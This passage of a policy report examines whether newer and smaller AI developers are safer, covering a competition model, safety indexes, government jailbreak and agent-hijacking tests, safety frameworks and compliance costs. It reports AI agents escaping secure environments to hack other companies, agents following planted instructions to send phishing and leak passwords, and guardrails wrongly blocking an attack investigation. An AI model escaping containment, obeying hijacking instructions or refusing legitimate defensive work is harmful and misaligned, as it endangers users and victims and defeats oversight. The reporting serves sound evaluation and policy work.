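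The paper represents each model as a formula fitted to examples. For any request, one answer would be most useful to the customer and another would be safest. *L* is the average squared difference between the two, so it measures how far usefulness and safety conflict. It is both the performance loss of a perfectly safe model and the safety loss of a model trained only to be useful. *τ* is the largest safety loss a company can have before its reputation suffers.

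The established company labels a share *α* of its training examples with the most useful answers and the rest with the safest ones. If it has unlimited data, its model learns a weighted average of the two. Its performance loss is (1 − *α*)<sup>2</sup>*L* and its safety loss is *α*<sup>2</sup>*L*. To perform as well as it can without damaging its reputation, it raises *α* until the safety loss equals *τ*. That leaves a performance loss of:

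(√*L* − √*τ*)<sup>2</sup>

If *L* is 1 and *τ* is 0.25, the company labels half its examples each way and has a performance loss of 0.25. More data can't reduce this loss, because it comes from the safety requirement. A newcomer that nobody is watching can label every example with the most useful answer, and its only disadvantage is a shortage of data. It matches the company's performance once it has enough data to bring its loss down to 0.25.

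The next table shows what happens when the public tolerates more from the established company. The last column assumes that a newcomer's loss falls with more data at a rate researchers have estimated for language models. The theory gives growth rates rather than exact amounts, so these figures are approximate.

| Safety loss the established company may have (*τ*) | Its examples labelled for usefulness | Its performance loss | Data the newcomer needs, relative to the first row |
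|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.36 | 60% | 0.16 | 4 |
| 0.49 | 70% | 0.09 | 20 |
| 0.64 | 80% | 0.04 | 220 |

The stricter the public is with the established company, the easier it is for a newcomer that nobody is watching to enter the market. The newcomer wins customers by being less safe.

The newcomer's advantage is smaller when the established company has limited data. If the established company's dataset is small, the newcomer needs about as much data. Over a middle range, every tenfold increase in the established company's data multiplies the amount the newcomer needs by about 5.6. Beyond that range, the amount stops growing.

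The advantage also shrinks if the newcomer faces scrutiny of its own. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare the best performance each company could reach with unlimited data under its own safety limit. At first, if this difference is halved, the newcomer needs about 8 times as much data. When the difference is already small, halving it again means the newcomer needs about 15 times as much or more. If both companies faced the same limit, no finite amount of data would let the newcomer match a rival with unlimited data.

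Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that this kind of entry risks "a race to the bottom for safety". They argue that newcomers might face less scrutiny because some rules apply only to developers that train with a lot of compute, and because the public is more likely to discover faults in a model that millions of people use. Both reasons are plausible, but the researchers assume the difference in scrutiny and don't measure it. They also don't examine what happens to the newcomer after it enters. If success brings it as much scrutiny as its rival, it may have to become safer and lose the advantage that let it enter.

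In this model, safety makes a product less useful, and only the established company loses much by neglecting it. In Tsoy's, extra safety data reduces accidents without making the product less useful, and every firm pays for its accidents at the same rate. A new developer is more likely to be careful if its customers can easily trace an accident to its AI model, and less likely if its main selling point is that the model refuses less often.

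### What happened in other industries

The best evidence that competition can improve safety comes from English hospitals. Until 2006, doctors in the National Health Service generally referred patients to a local hospital. That year, as part of a set of reforms, the government told doctors to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals, and a new website let patients compare waiting times. Hospitals received a payment based on each patient's diagnosis, so they couldn't compete by charging less.

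The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) describes a study of the reforms by Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, which compared hospitals with many nearby rivals to hospitals with few. After the reforms, 30-day survival after a heart attack was 2.3 percentage points higher where competition was strongest than where it was weakest. There was a similar gap in deaths from all causes within 28 days. The hospitals facing competition had no statistically detectable increase in total spending or spending per patient. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), a separate study of the same reforms, also found that heart-attack deaths fell among patients in more competitive areas.

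Patients moved towards hospitals with shorter waits, fewer infections and better heart-attack survival, but they were choosing where to have planned treatment. People having a heart attack rarely compare hospitals, so the improvement in survival probably came from hospitals being better run. A 2015 survey that the American Economic Association cites found better management practices at hospitals with more competition, which supports this explanation. But the reforms made it easier to switch between existing hospitals, so the results don't show what would happen if more hospitals opened.

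Competition had the opposite result in vehicle inspection in New York State. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations. Stations with more local competitors passed considerably more vehicles, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New stations also used leniency to attract their first customers, much like the unwatched newcomer in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model. Price competition was limited in both industries, so that alone can't explain why hospitals improved and inspections got worse. The likelier explanation is that patients suffer from poor treatment, while drivers benefit from a lenient test and everyone nearby breathes the exhaust.

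Airlines show how competition might affect safety through profits. In 1978, the United States began to let airlines set their own fares and choose their routes, but it continued to regulate their safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, particularly if they were small. Yet flying as a whole kept getting safer after deregulation. Fiercer competition may therefore have strained weaker airlines without making the industry more dangerous, at least while inspectors could ground unsafe planes.

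Competition can leave a bank with less to lose. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, examined large American banks after governments loosened restrictions on competition. Banks with more market power held more capital and had a lower risk of default. He argued that competition had made a banking licence less valuable, so owners had less reason to protect it. Insured depositors had little reason to leave a risky bank, because the insurer would repay them if the bank failed. Other economists argue that competition can make banks safer, because cheaper loans are easier to repay.

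One AI model can resemble all four industries, depending on who uses it and what goes wrong.

| Industry | Who suffers from poor safety | Can customers judge safety? | Closest case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Patients | Partly, from published results | An AI agent that might delete its owner's files |
| Vehicle inspection | The public | They mainly want a pass | A user who wants help that a stricter model would refuse |
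| Airlines | Passengers and crew | Rarely, because crashes are uncommon | A developer under financial strain that cuts back on testing |
| Banks | The insurer and the wider economy | Insured depositors have little reason to try | A developer that couldn't pay for a disaster it caused |

Hospitals are the most encouraging comparison, but unlike those hospitals, AI developers can cut their prices. A careful developer with higher costs may lose customers who can't see what the extra money buys, even when those customers would bear the harm. Hospitals also treat enough heart attacks for researchers to compare death rates, while AI buyers often have to rely on test scores, which may not predict accidents in use.

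The vehicle inspection study fits misuse better. A user who wants a dangerous answer knows immediately whether the model has given it, and can try another developer's model within minutes. With more developers, it is more likely that at least one model will answer. The airline and banking studies give reason to watch newcomers' finances as well as their products, since a startup running out of money has little profit or reputation left to protect. Racing to be first, as in the earlier models, is a separate pressure that can lead even a profitable company to cut its testing.

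### Do business buyers pay for safety?

Business customers probably provide the strongest commercial reason to build safer AI, because they may have to pay for its mistakes. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, predicts that businesses and governments will be more cautious buyers than consumers. Consumers may know too little to judge a product's risks, and other people may bear some of the harm. A developer that keeps its best models for its own use has no customers to satisfy, and outsiders may not find out what risks it is taking.

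A startup that sells software to hospitals or banks would therefore have more reason to invest in safety than one that sells companion chatbots to the public. CNAS is also unsure how much of the market will go to cheap models that are merely good enough. The larger that share, the harder it will be for a developer to charge extra for safety.

These expectations are based on existing research and dozens of confidential interviews with developers, business users, investors and officials. The interviews can help explain what buyers worry about, but they don't measure how much more buyers pay for a safer model or how often buyers leave an unsafe supplier. Contract records would be more informative. If two developers offered similar models at similar prices, researchers could check whether the one with better safety results won more contracts. After a well-publicised accident, they could compare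 the developer's renewal rate with those of its rivals.

Researchers would also have to distinguish between kinds of safety. A bank may pay more for a model that keeps its customers' data private, gives consistent answers and doesn't damage its systems, because these qualities protect the bank. It gains almost nothing from safeguards that stop a stranger from using the model to design a virus, so its willingness to pay for the first kind of safety is poor evidence that it would pay for the second.

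Governments have more reason than other customers to care about harm to others, because they may have to deal with the consequences. CNAS recommends that governments use their purchasing to create demand for safe and secure AI, and that developers disclose more about their safety so that customers and investors can act on it. Disclosure would help a careful newcomer prove itself to buyers who already want a safer product. A government that wanted to reward the newcomer for preventing harm to strangers would have to require such prevention in its own contracts or make developers bear more of the cost of that harm through liability rules.

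## Have newer and smaller developers been safer in practice?

Newer and smaller developers have mostly not been safer. The most detailed public rating puts three companies founded in 2023 in the last three places, and government testers have found weaker safeguards in several Chinese developers' models than in those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic is the exception among newer developers, since it ranks first and larger rivals adopted safety policies resembling the one it published in 2023. Anthropic and those rivals have since weakened their policies.

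### How nine developers rate

The rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff gathered company documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). They were given 37 indicators and chose how much weight to give each. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas.

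The table includes two of those areas. "Safety framework" is the grade for a company's published plan for managing severe risks. "Current harms" is closer to a measure of behaviour because it is based on standard safety tests and reported incidents.

| Developer | Founded | Weights of main models | Overall score | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Closed | 2.66 | B− | B− |
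| OpenAI | 2015 | Mostly closed | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Mostly closed | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 2004 | Mixed | 1.32 | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | 2019 | Mostly open | 0.88 | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | Mostly open | 0.87 | D− | C− |
| xAI | 2023 | Mostly closed | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Open | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 2023 | Mostly open | 0.33 | F | F |

Younger companies did worse on the whole. The three founded in 2023 average 0.48, compared with 1.47 for the five older than Anthropic. But there are so few companies that counting one unusual one, Anthropic, among the young more than doubles their average, to 1.03.

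Four of the largest spenders on AI got the four highest scores, and they can afford big safety teams and people to document their work. But money alone isn't enough for a high score. Z.ai spends very little by frontier standards and still scored slightly higher than xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Anthropic counts as an entrant in this report, but it stopped being a small developer long ago.

The effect of openness is harder to judge because it is difficult to separate from the effect of country. Four of the bottom five companies release the weights of most of their main models, and three of those four are Chinese. Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That is a fair objection to some indicators, such as whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which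 a developer can hardly do once anyone can download the weights. But an open-weight developer can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral got an F in every area except information sharing, where it got a D−.

The results also depend on how much companies cooperate. The five companies out of nine that answered the survey took the top five places. xAI answered for the previous edition but not for this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or answering them may give reviewers more to praise. Two indicators reward cooperation with the Future of Life Institute fairly directly. One counts answering its survey, and the other counts endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute also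 acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

The index leaves out Ai2 and Safe Superintelligence, two newcomers that would make the comparison more varied. Ai2, the non-profit behind Olmo, has no model near the frontier. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, said at its launch that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Until it releases a product, it can't harm customers, but outsiders have nothing to test and must take its approach to safety largely on trust.

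### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about matters such as their training data, their models' risks and the steps they take to reduce those risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40 out of 100, markedly lower than the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

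That fall may overstate how much more secretive companies have become. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and raised the standard for several old ones. It also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and the image company Midjourney for the first time, and two of these four scored very low.

A company's age and size predict little about its score. IBM, by far the oldest company in the index, scored 95. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest results since the index began in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that neither discloses anything about its training data, its models' risks or its precautions. It concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company values it, because the industry has no common incentive to be open.

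Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted reports on their own models, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, as well as the far smaller Writer and AI21 Labs. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six companies, including Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. So small developers are able to produce these reports, though several well-funded newcomers didn't submit one.

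Transparency helps outside researchers, but it doesn't make a product safe. A company could score well by describing a dangerous model in detail.

Frontier safety policies relate more directly to risk. In them, developers explain which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Its list includes Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, as well as Cohere and Magic, a startup that develops AI for writing code.

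Lack of staff is therefore a poor excuse for having no safety policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and fourteen other companies promised to publish one. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that neither Mistral nor Z.ai had done so.

### When policy and behaviour differ

A published safety policy is a weak guide to how a company's models behave, at least in the lower half of the table. xAI has a safety framework but got an F for current harms. The reviewers pointed to reports that its Grok model had produced large numbers of sexual images of real people, including children. They also noted that xAI's framework gives nobody clear authority to act when a model crosses one of its risk thresholds. Z.ai and Alibaba have no framework, yet both got a C− for current harms, and one reviewer thought Alibaba's safety test results were better than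 expected.

Large and established companies have poor records too. Meta has published a framework but got a D− for current harms, partly because of a $375 million jury verdict against it over children's safety. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they link to chatbots. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure environments in 2026 and hacked into other companies. These two companies have the highest overall scores in the index, so neither size nor a good rating ensures safety.

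Counting incidents would still compare developers unfairly. The largest companies have far more users, so more can go wrong, and more people are watching them. They also find misuse because they look for it. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could find this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. If someone used a DeepSeek model for the same purpose on their own computer, DeepSeek would have no record of it. A fair comparison would need rates of incidents per use under similar monitoring, and nobody has those figures for open-weight models.

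Safety tests avoid some of these problems because testers can put the same questions to every model. But developers choose which results to publish. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The model was about two months behind the best American models according to DeepSeek's own figures, but about eight months behind on a set of tests that CAISI had chosen before seeing the results (CAISI, 2026). The evaluation measured ability, but developers' claims about safety call for the same caution.

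### Independent tests of newer developers' models

The worst result for a newer developer comes from September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports two main findings about safeguards. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

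The testers sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get a model to comply with ones it was trained to refuse. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The testers also tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions that would divert them from the user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

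These differences are large, but they don't show that newcomers in general are less safe. The Trump administration had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The directive influenced which models were compared, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. The test included no American or European startup except Anthropic, so it can't show whether DeepSeek's weak safeguards came from its youth, budget, country or priorities. Open weights alone are unlikely to be the reason, because one of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has them.

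Some later tests of Chinese models don't help much with this question. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, for ability and censorship only. The model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. This is a reason to distrust it on politics, but little evidence of whether it would help someone commit a crime. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered ability and cost but not safeguards, so it can't show whether DeepSeek has fixed the problems of 2025.

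A test of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 gave more mixed results. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. The testers wrote 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyber attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Public hijacking attacks never succeeded against it, and it held out longer against CAISI's automated attacks than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American models.

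But its refusals depended on how a request looked. The testers gave the model ten tasks that involved writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. The tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, and the model never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

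The comparison is somewhat unfair to Z.ai. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai uses on its own service. CAISI also relied on prompts alone, while anyone who runs the model themselves can remove its tendency to refuse. CAISI therefore calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

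Still, GLM-5.2 did well against the kind of attack that DeepSeek's model had nearly always failed to resist, and its developer had no published safety framework. The two evaluations used different requests and jailbreaks, so their percentages aren't comparable. But the results suggest that a developer with modest revenue can train a model to refuse openly malicious requests if it tries.

Moonshot's next model shows why weak safeguards and weak abilities need separate measurements. In July 2026, British and American testers examined Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tasks:

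- *Writing exploits.* The testers used 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.
- *Attacking a network.* In a simulated 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average.

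K3's lower scores don't make it the safer product, because the testers had switched off the American companies' filters to measure full ability. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work, whereas an ordinary customer of OpenAI or Anthropic would have to get past the filters. The results are preliminary, and real companies, unlike the simulated one, have people and software defending them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the British testers think their cyber evaluations may slightly underestimate open models, because they didn't tune their methods to those models.

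The developer of a closed model could repair a fault like K3's. Developers of open-weight models can't recall them, so they have more reason to test thoroughly before release, but few do. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices for such models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. A developer could reasonably dispute the standards, which are the researchers' own proposal, but meeting none of them still suggests weak testing.

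A model that refuses more isn't always more useful for safety. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to use advanced Claude models to analyse the attack. The models' guardrails misclassified the investigation as an attempted exploit and blocked it, according to CBS News. The staff used open-weight models instead. A test that only counts refusals of dangerous-looking requests would not measure how strict safeguards can hinder the victims of an attack.

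### Did Anthropic's entry raise standards?

Anthropic hoped to set a safety standard that its rivals would copy, even if doing so put them at some disadvantage. In September 2023 it published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which defined "AI Safety Levels" loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired certain dangerous abilities with the security and precautions they would require. If a model reached the next level before the precautions were ready, Anthropic would pause.

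| Date | Developer | Step |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Publishes its scaling policy, with a promise to pause if precautions fall behind |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Publishes the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Publishes its *Frontier Safety Framework* |
| February 2025 | Meta and xAI | Meta publishes a framework and xAI a draft |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system |
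| February 2026 | Anthropic | Makes pausing depend on its lead over rivals |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company |

The order of events and the similarity of the policies, which all tie stronger precautions to evidence of dangerous abilities, are consistent with the idea that Anthropic led and others followed. But other people were also encouraging developers to adopt such policies. Staff at the organisation now called METR had helped develop the idea and were recommending it to other developers. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Meta and xAI were among the companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks, so their policies may owe more to governments than to Anthropic's example.

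Anthropic probably made it easier for governments to ask for such policies, because it had shown that a company could write one without leaving the market. We can't observe what would have happened without Anthropic, but records of what OpenAI's and Google's managers discussed while drafting their frameworks would be better evidence of its influence than the dates.

There is also little sign that rivals gave up much. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that the frameworks seldom specify a measurable threshold, so outsiders can't easily tell when a company should have acted. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers, and it isn't clear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against its executives' wishes. Anthropic's framework got the best grade, and reviewers credited its detailed definitions and its named officer responsible for the policy, but one noted that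 the company had no independent audit. The entrant wasn't ahead on everything, since two reviewers thought OpenAI's risk assessments covered the widest range of dangers.

The clearest case of a rival copying Anthropic came in September 2026. Dario Amodei called for the industry to control the pace of AI development and committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside testers who would work within the company. Sam Altman agreed and pledged in direct response that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The pledge could delay OpenAI's products if the evaluators find problems. But both companies had just had serious incidents and needed to reassure the public, so Altman had reasons of his own to agree. The pledge's value will depend on how much access the evaluators get and whether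 they can publish what they find.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic did not keep its original promise to pause. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One Future of Life Institute reviewer judged that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

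But it can't have started the trend, because OpenAI had added its own escape clause ten months earlier. The April 2025 version of its framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also backed away from earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything lasting.

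Military work followed a similar course. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all relaxed earlier bans on military uses of their models, while xAI and Mistral sought defence contracts. The newcomers may have made it harder for the others to refuse, but governments were also offering money and applying pressure, and the index doesn't separate these causes. Anthropic kept some limits and gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

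There is a serious argument for a developer to pause only if others do. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the less careful ones set the pace. In the racing models described earlier, a single developer's restraint achieves much less than a common limit. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. They would do it only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The companies left open what would trigger such a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

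If a company will pause only when it has a large enough lead, a pause is least likely when several developers are close together, which is also when the racing models predict the most pressure to cut corners. A subsidy that brought another company up to the frontier would shorten the leaders' lead and give Anthropic less reason to pause under the 2026 policy.

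## Do safety rules keep small developers out?

Safety rules can keep small developers out because much of the cost of complying is about the same for firms of any size. But the American laws on frontier AI exclude nearly all small developers, and the EU's heaviest duties for AI models apply only to those that cost well over $10 million to train. For most newcomers, getting chips is a much bigger obstacle than compliance.

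### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates what a draft of the EU's AI Act would have cost developers. The non-profit was arguing for stricter rules, so it had a reason to prefer low figures. However, it used the most demanding draft then under negotiation and assumed San Francisco salaries, both of which would tend to raise the estimate.

For a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the Future Society estimated a total cost of about €820,000. This covers five extra staff testing the model for three months, an outside evaluation, and paperwork, including a quality management system. The table converts the total at $1.09 to the euro and assumes one new model a year. The estimate doesn't list security separately, so the table adds two security engineers at €200,000 each, the salary the Future Society used for operations and legal staff.

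| Yearly cost | Amount | Share of a $5 million budget | Share of a $5 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | $395,000 | 7.9% | 0.008% |
| Outside evaluation | $110,000 | 2.2% | 0.002% |
| Documentation and quality management | $392,000 | 7.8% | 0.008% |
| Security staff (assumed) | $436,000 | 8.7% | 0.009% |
| Total | $1.33 million | 26.7% | 0.027% |

A large company would spend more than this, since it releases more models and has more to protect, but even a hundred times as much would be only 2.7 per cent of its budget. According to the Future Society's figures, a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes 33 times the investment of one trained with 10<sup>24</sup>, while compliance costs only 1.7 times as much.

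The Future Society called these costs negligible, at 1.34 per cent of the investment in the smaller model and 0.07 per cent in the larger. The first percentage is misleading for a small developer because two-thirds of the assumed investment is a €41 million staff bill, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. Ai2 spent about $2.75 million on compute to train a version of Olmo 3 roughly the size of the smaller model, and the €820,000 cost estimated for that model would have added almost a third to Ai2's compute bill.

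Some compliance costs also fall mostly in the first year. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* describes California's official estimate for a different set of rules, which require businesses to assess the risks of processing personal information. The state expected businesses to spend between $89 million and $354 million in total in the first year, and 15 to 30 per cent of that in later years. If frontier AI rules follow the same pattern, a newcomer will pay the full first-year cost while its established rivals pay the lower cost of later years.

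### Whom the rules cover

The EU and three American states use training compute to decide which developers to regulate. Reaching the EU's lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP costs about $140,000 to $280,000, at the late-2026 price of $2 to $4 per chip-hour and with H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. Reaching the EU's higher threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> costs $14 million to $28 million, and reaching the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> costs $140 million to $280 million.

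The duties below come from the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version the Illinois Senate passed.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Applies from |
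|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general rules | Developers of models that generate language, images or video and took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, follow copyright law, summarise the training data | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" rules | Developers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Also notify the Commission, test for and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
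| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | All: publish a basic report on each model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large: publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents. Large developers also register and pay for the regulator | January 2027 |
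| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

None of these laws completely exempts a newcomer that trains a frontier model, but the American ones are lenient until it has substantial revenue. The $500 million threshold applies to revenue, not investment. Reflection AI, which raised more than $2 billion before releasing a model, could train one with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and still have only the basic duties. In New York and Illinois, the fines for failing to publish a report or disclose an incident apply only to large developers.

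Developers that grow large soon face the heavier duties. In Illinois, a developer needs an independent audit within its first year as a large developer, starting 90 days after it qualifies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer's revenue includes that of affiliated companies, so a startup may become "large" as soon as a technology giant buys it.

The three state laws do not apply to developers who train smaller models from scratch. Apertus, the Swiss public model, used about a sixteenth of the compute that would bring it under them. The EU's general rules do cover such models, and the compute in the sample NAIRR request would be just about enough to cross the lower threshold. Open-source developers are exempt from most of the EU paperwork, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They lose the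 exemption if they charge for the model or it counts as a systemic risk.

The state laws also appear not to cover people who adapt existing models, because they define a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself uses. In the EU, someone who modifies a model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then only has to document the changes. If only the original company knows that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant EU threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For a model without systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or some 23,000 H100-hours, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

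A firm that adapts a model may face a larger bill for how it uses the model. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, that apply regardless of the model's size. The Future Society cites the Commission's 2021 estimate of €20,000 to €30,000 for documenting a high-risk system and about €330,000 for a quality management system. A startup with a $5 million budget would spend almost 8 per cent of it on these two items. The Act lets the very smallest firms set up a simpler quality management system.

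The four laws pose little risk to people who only study models. The EU excludes models built solely for scientific research, and New York exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research.

The AI Act also requires EU countries to set up regulatory sandboxes, where a firm can develop and test an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing. A participant that follows the agreed plan in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act, though it remains liable for any harm. Britain's financial regulator has run a similar scheme since 2016. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after joining than comparable firms that hadn't. That is encouraging for entry, but it doesn't show that their products were safer. A sandbox is also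 more useful for a medical chatbot than for a frontier model.

### Do large companies want rules that exclude rivals?

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Such suspicions go back at least to 2023, when Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. A licence would be a much higher barrier than a duty to publish reports, because a newcomer couldn't operate without the agency's approval. But Altman also said the rules should spare small companies.

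The companies' later lobbying doesn't fit very well with the charge that the largest developers see strict rules as a way to shut out rivals. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, was stricter than SB 53. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it in 2024, as did investors in startups. Anthropic asked for changes and then gave the bill cautious support. The governor vetoed it.

Large developers have been more willing to support mild rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported Illinois' SB 315, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. SB 315 requires audits of these two companies but not of startups. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does have become law. This suggests industry influence,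 but the result is lenient rules for everyone more than barriers for newcomers.

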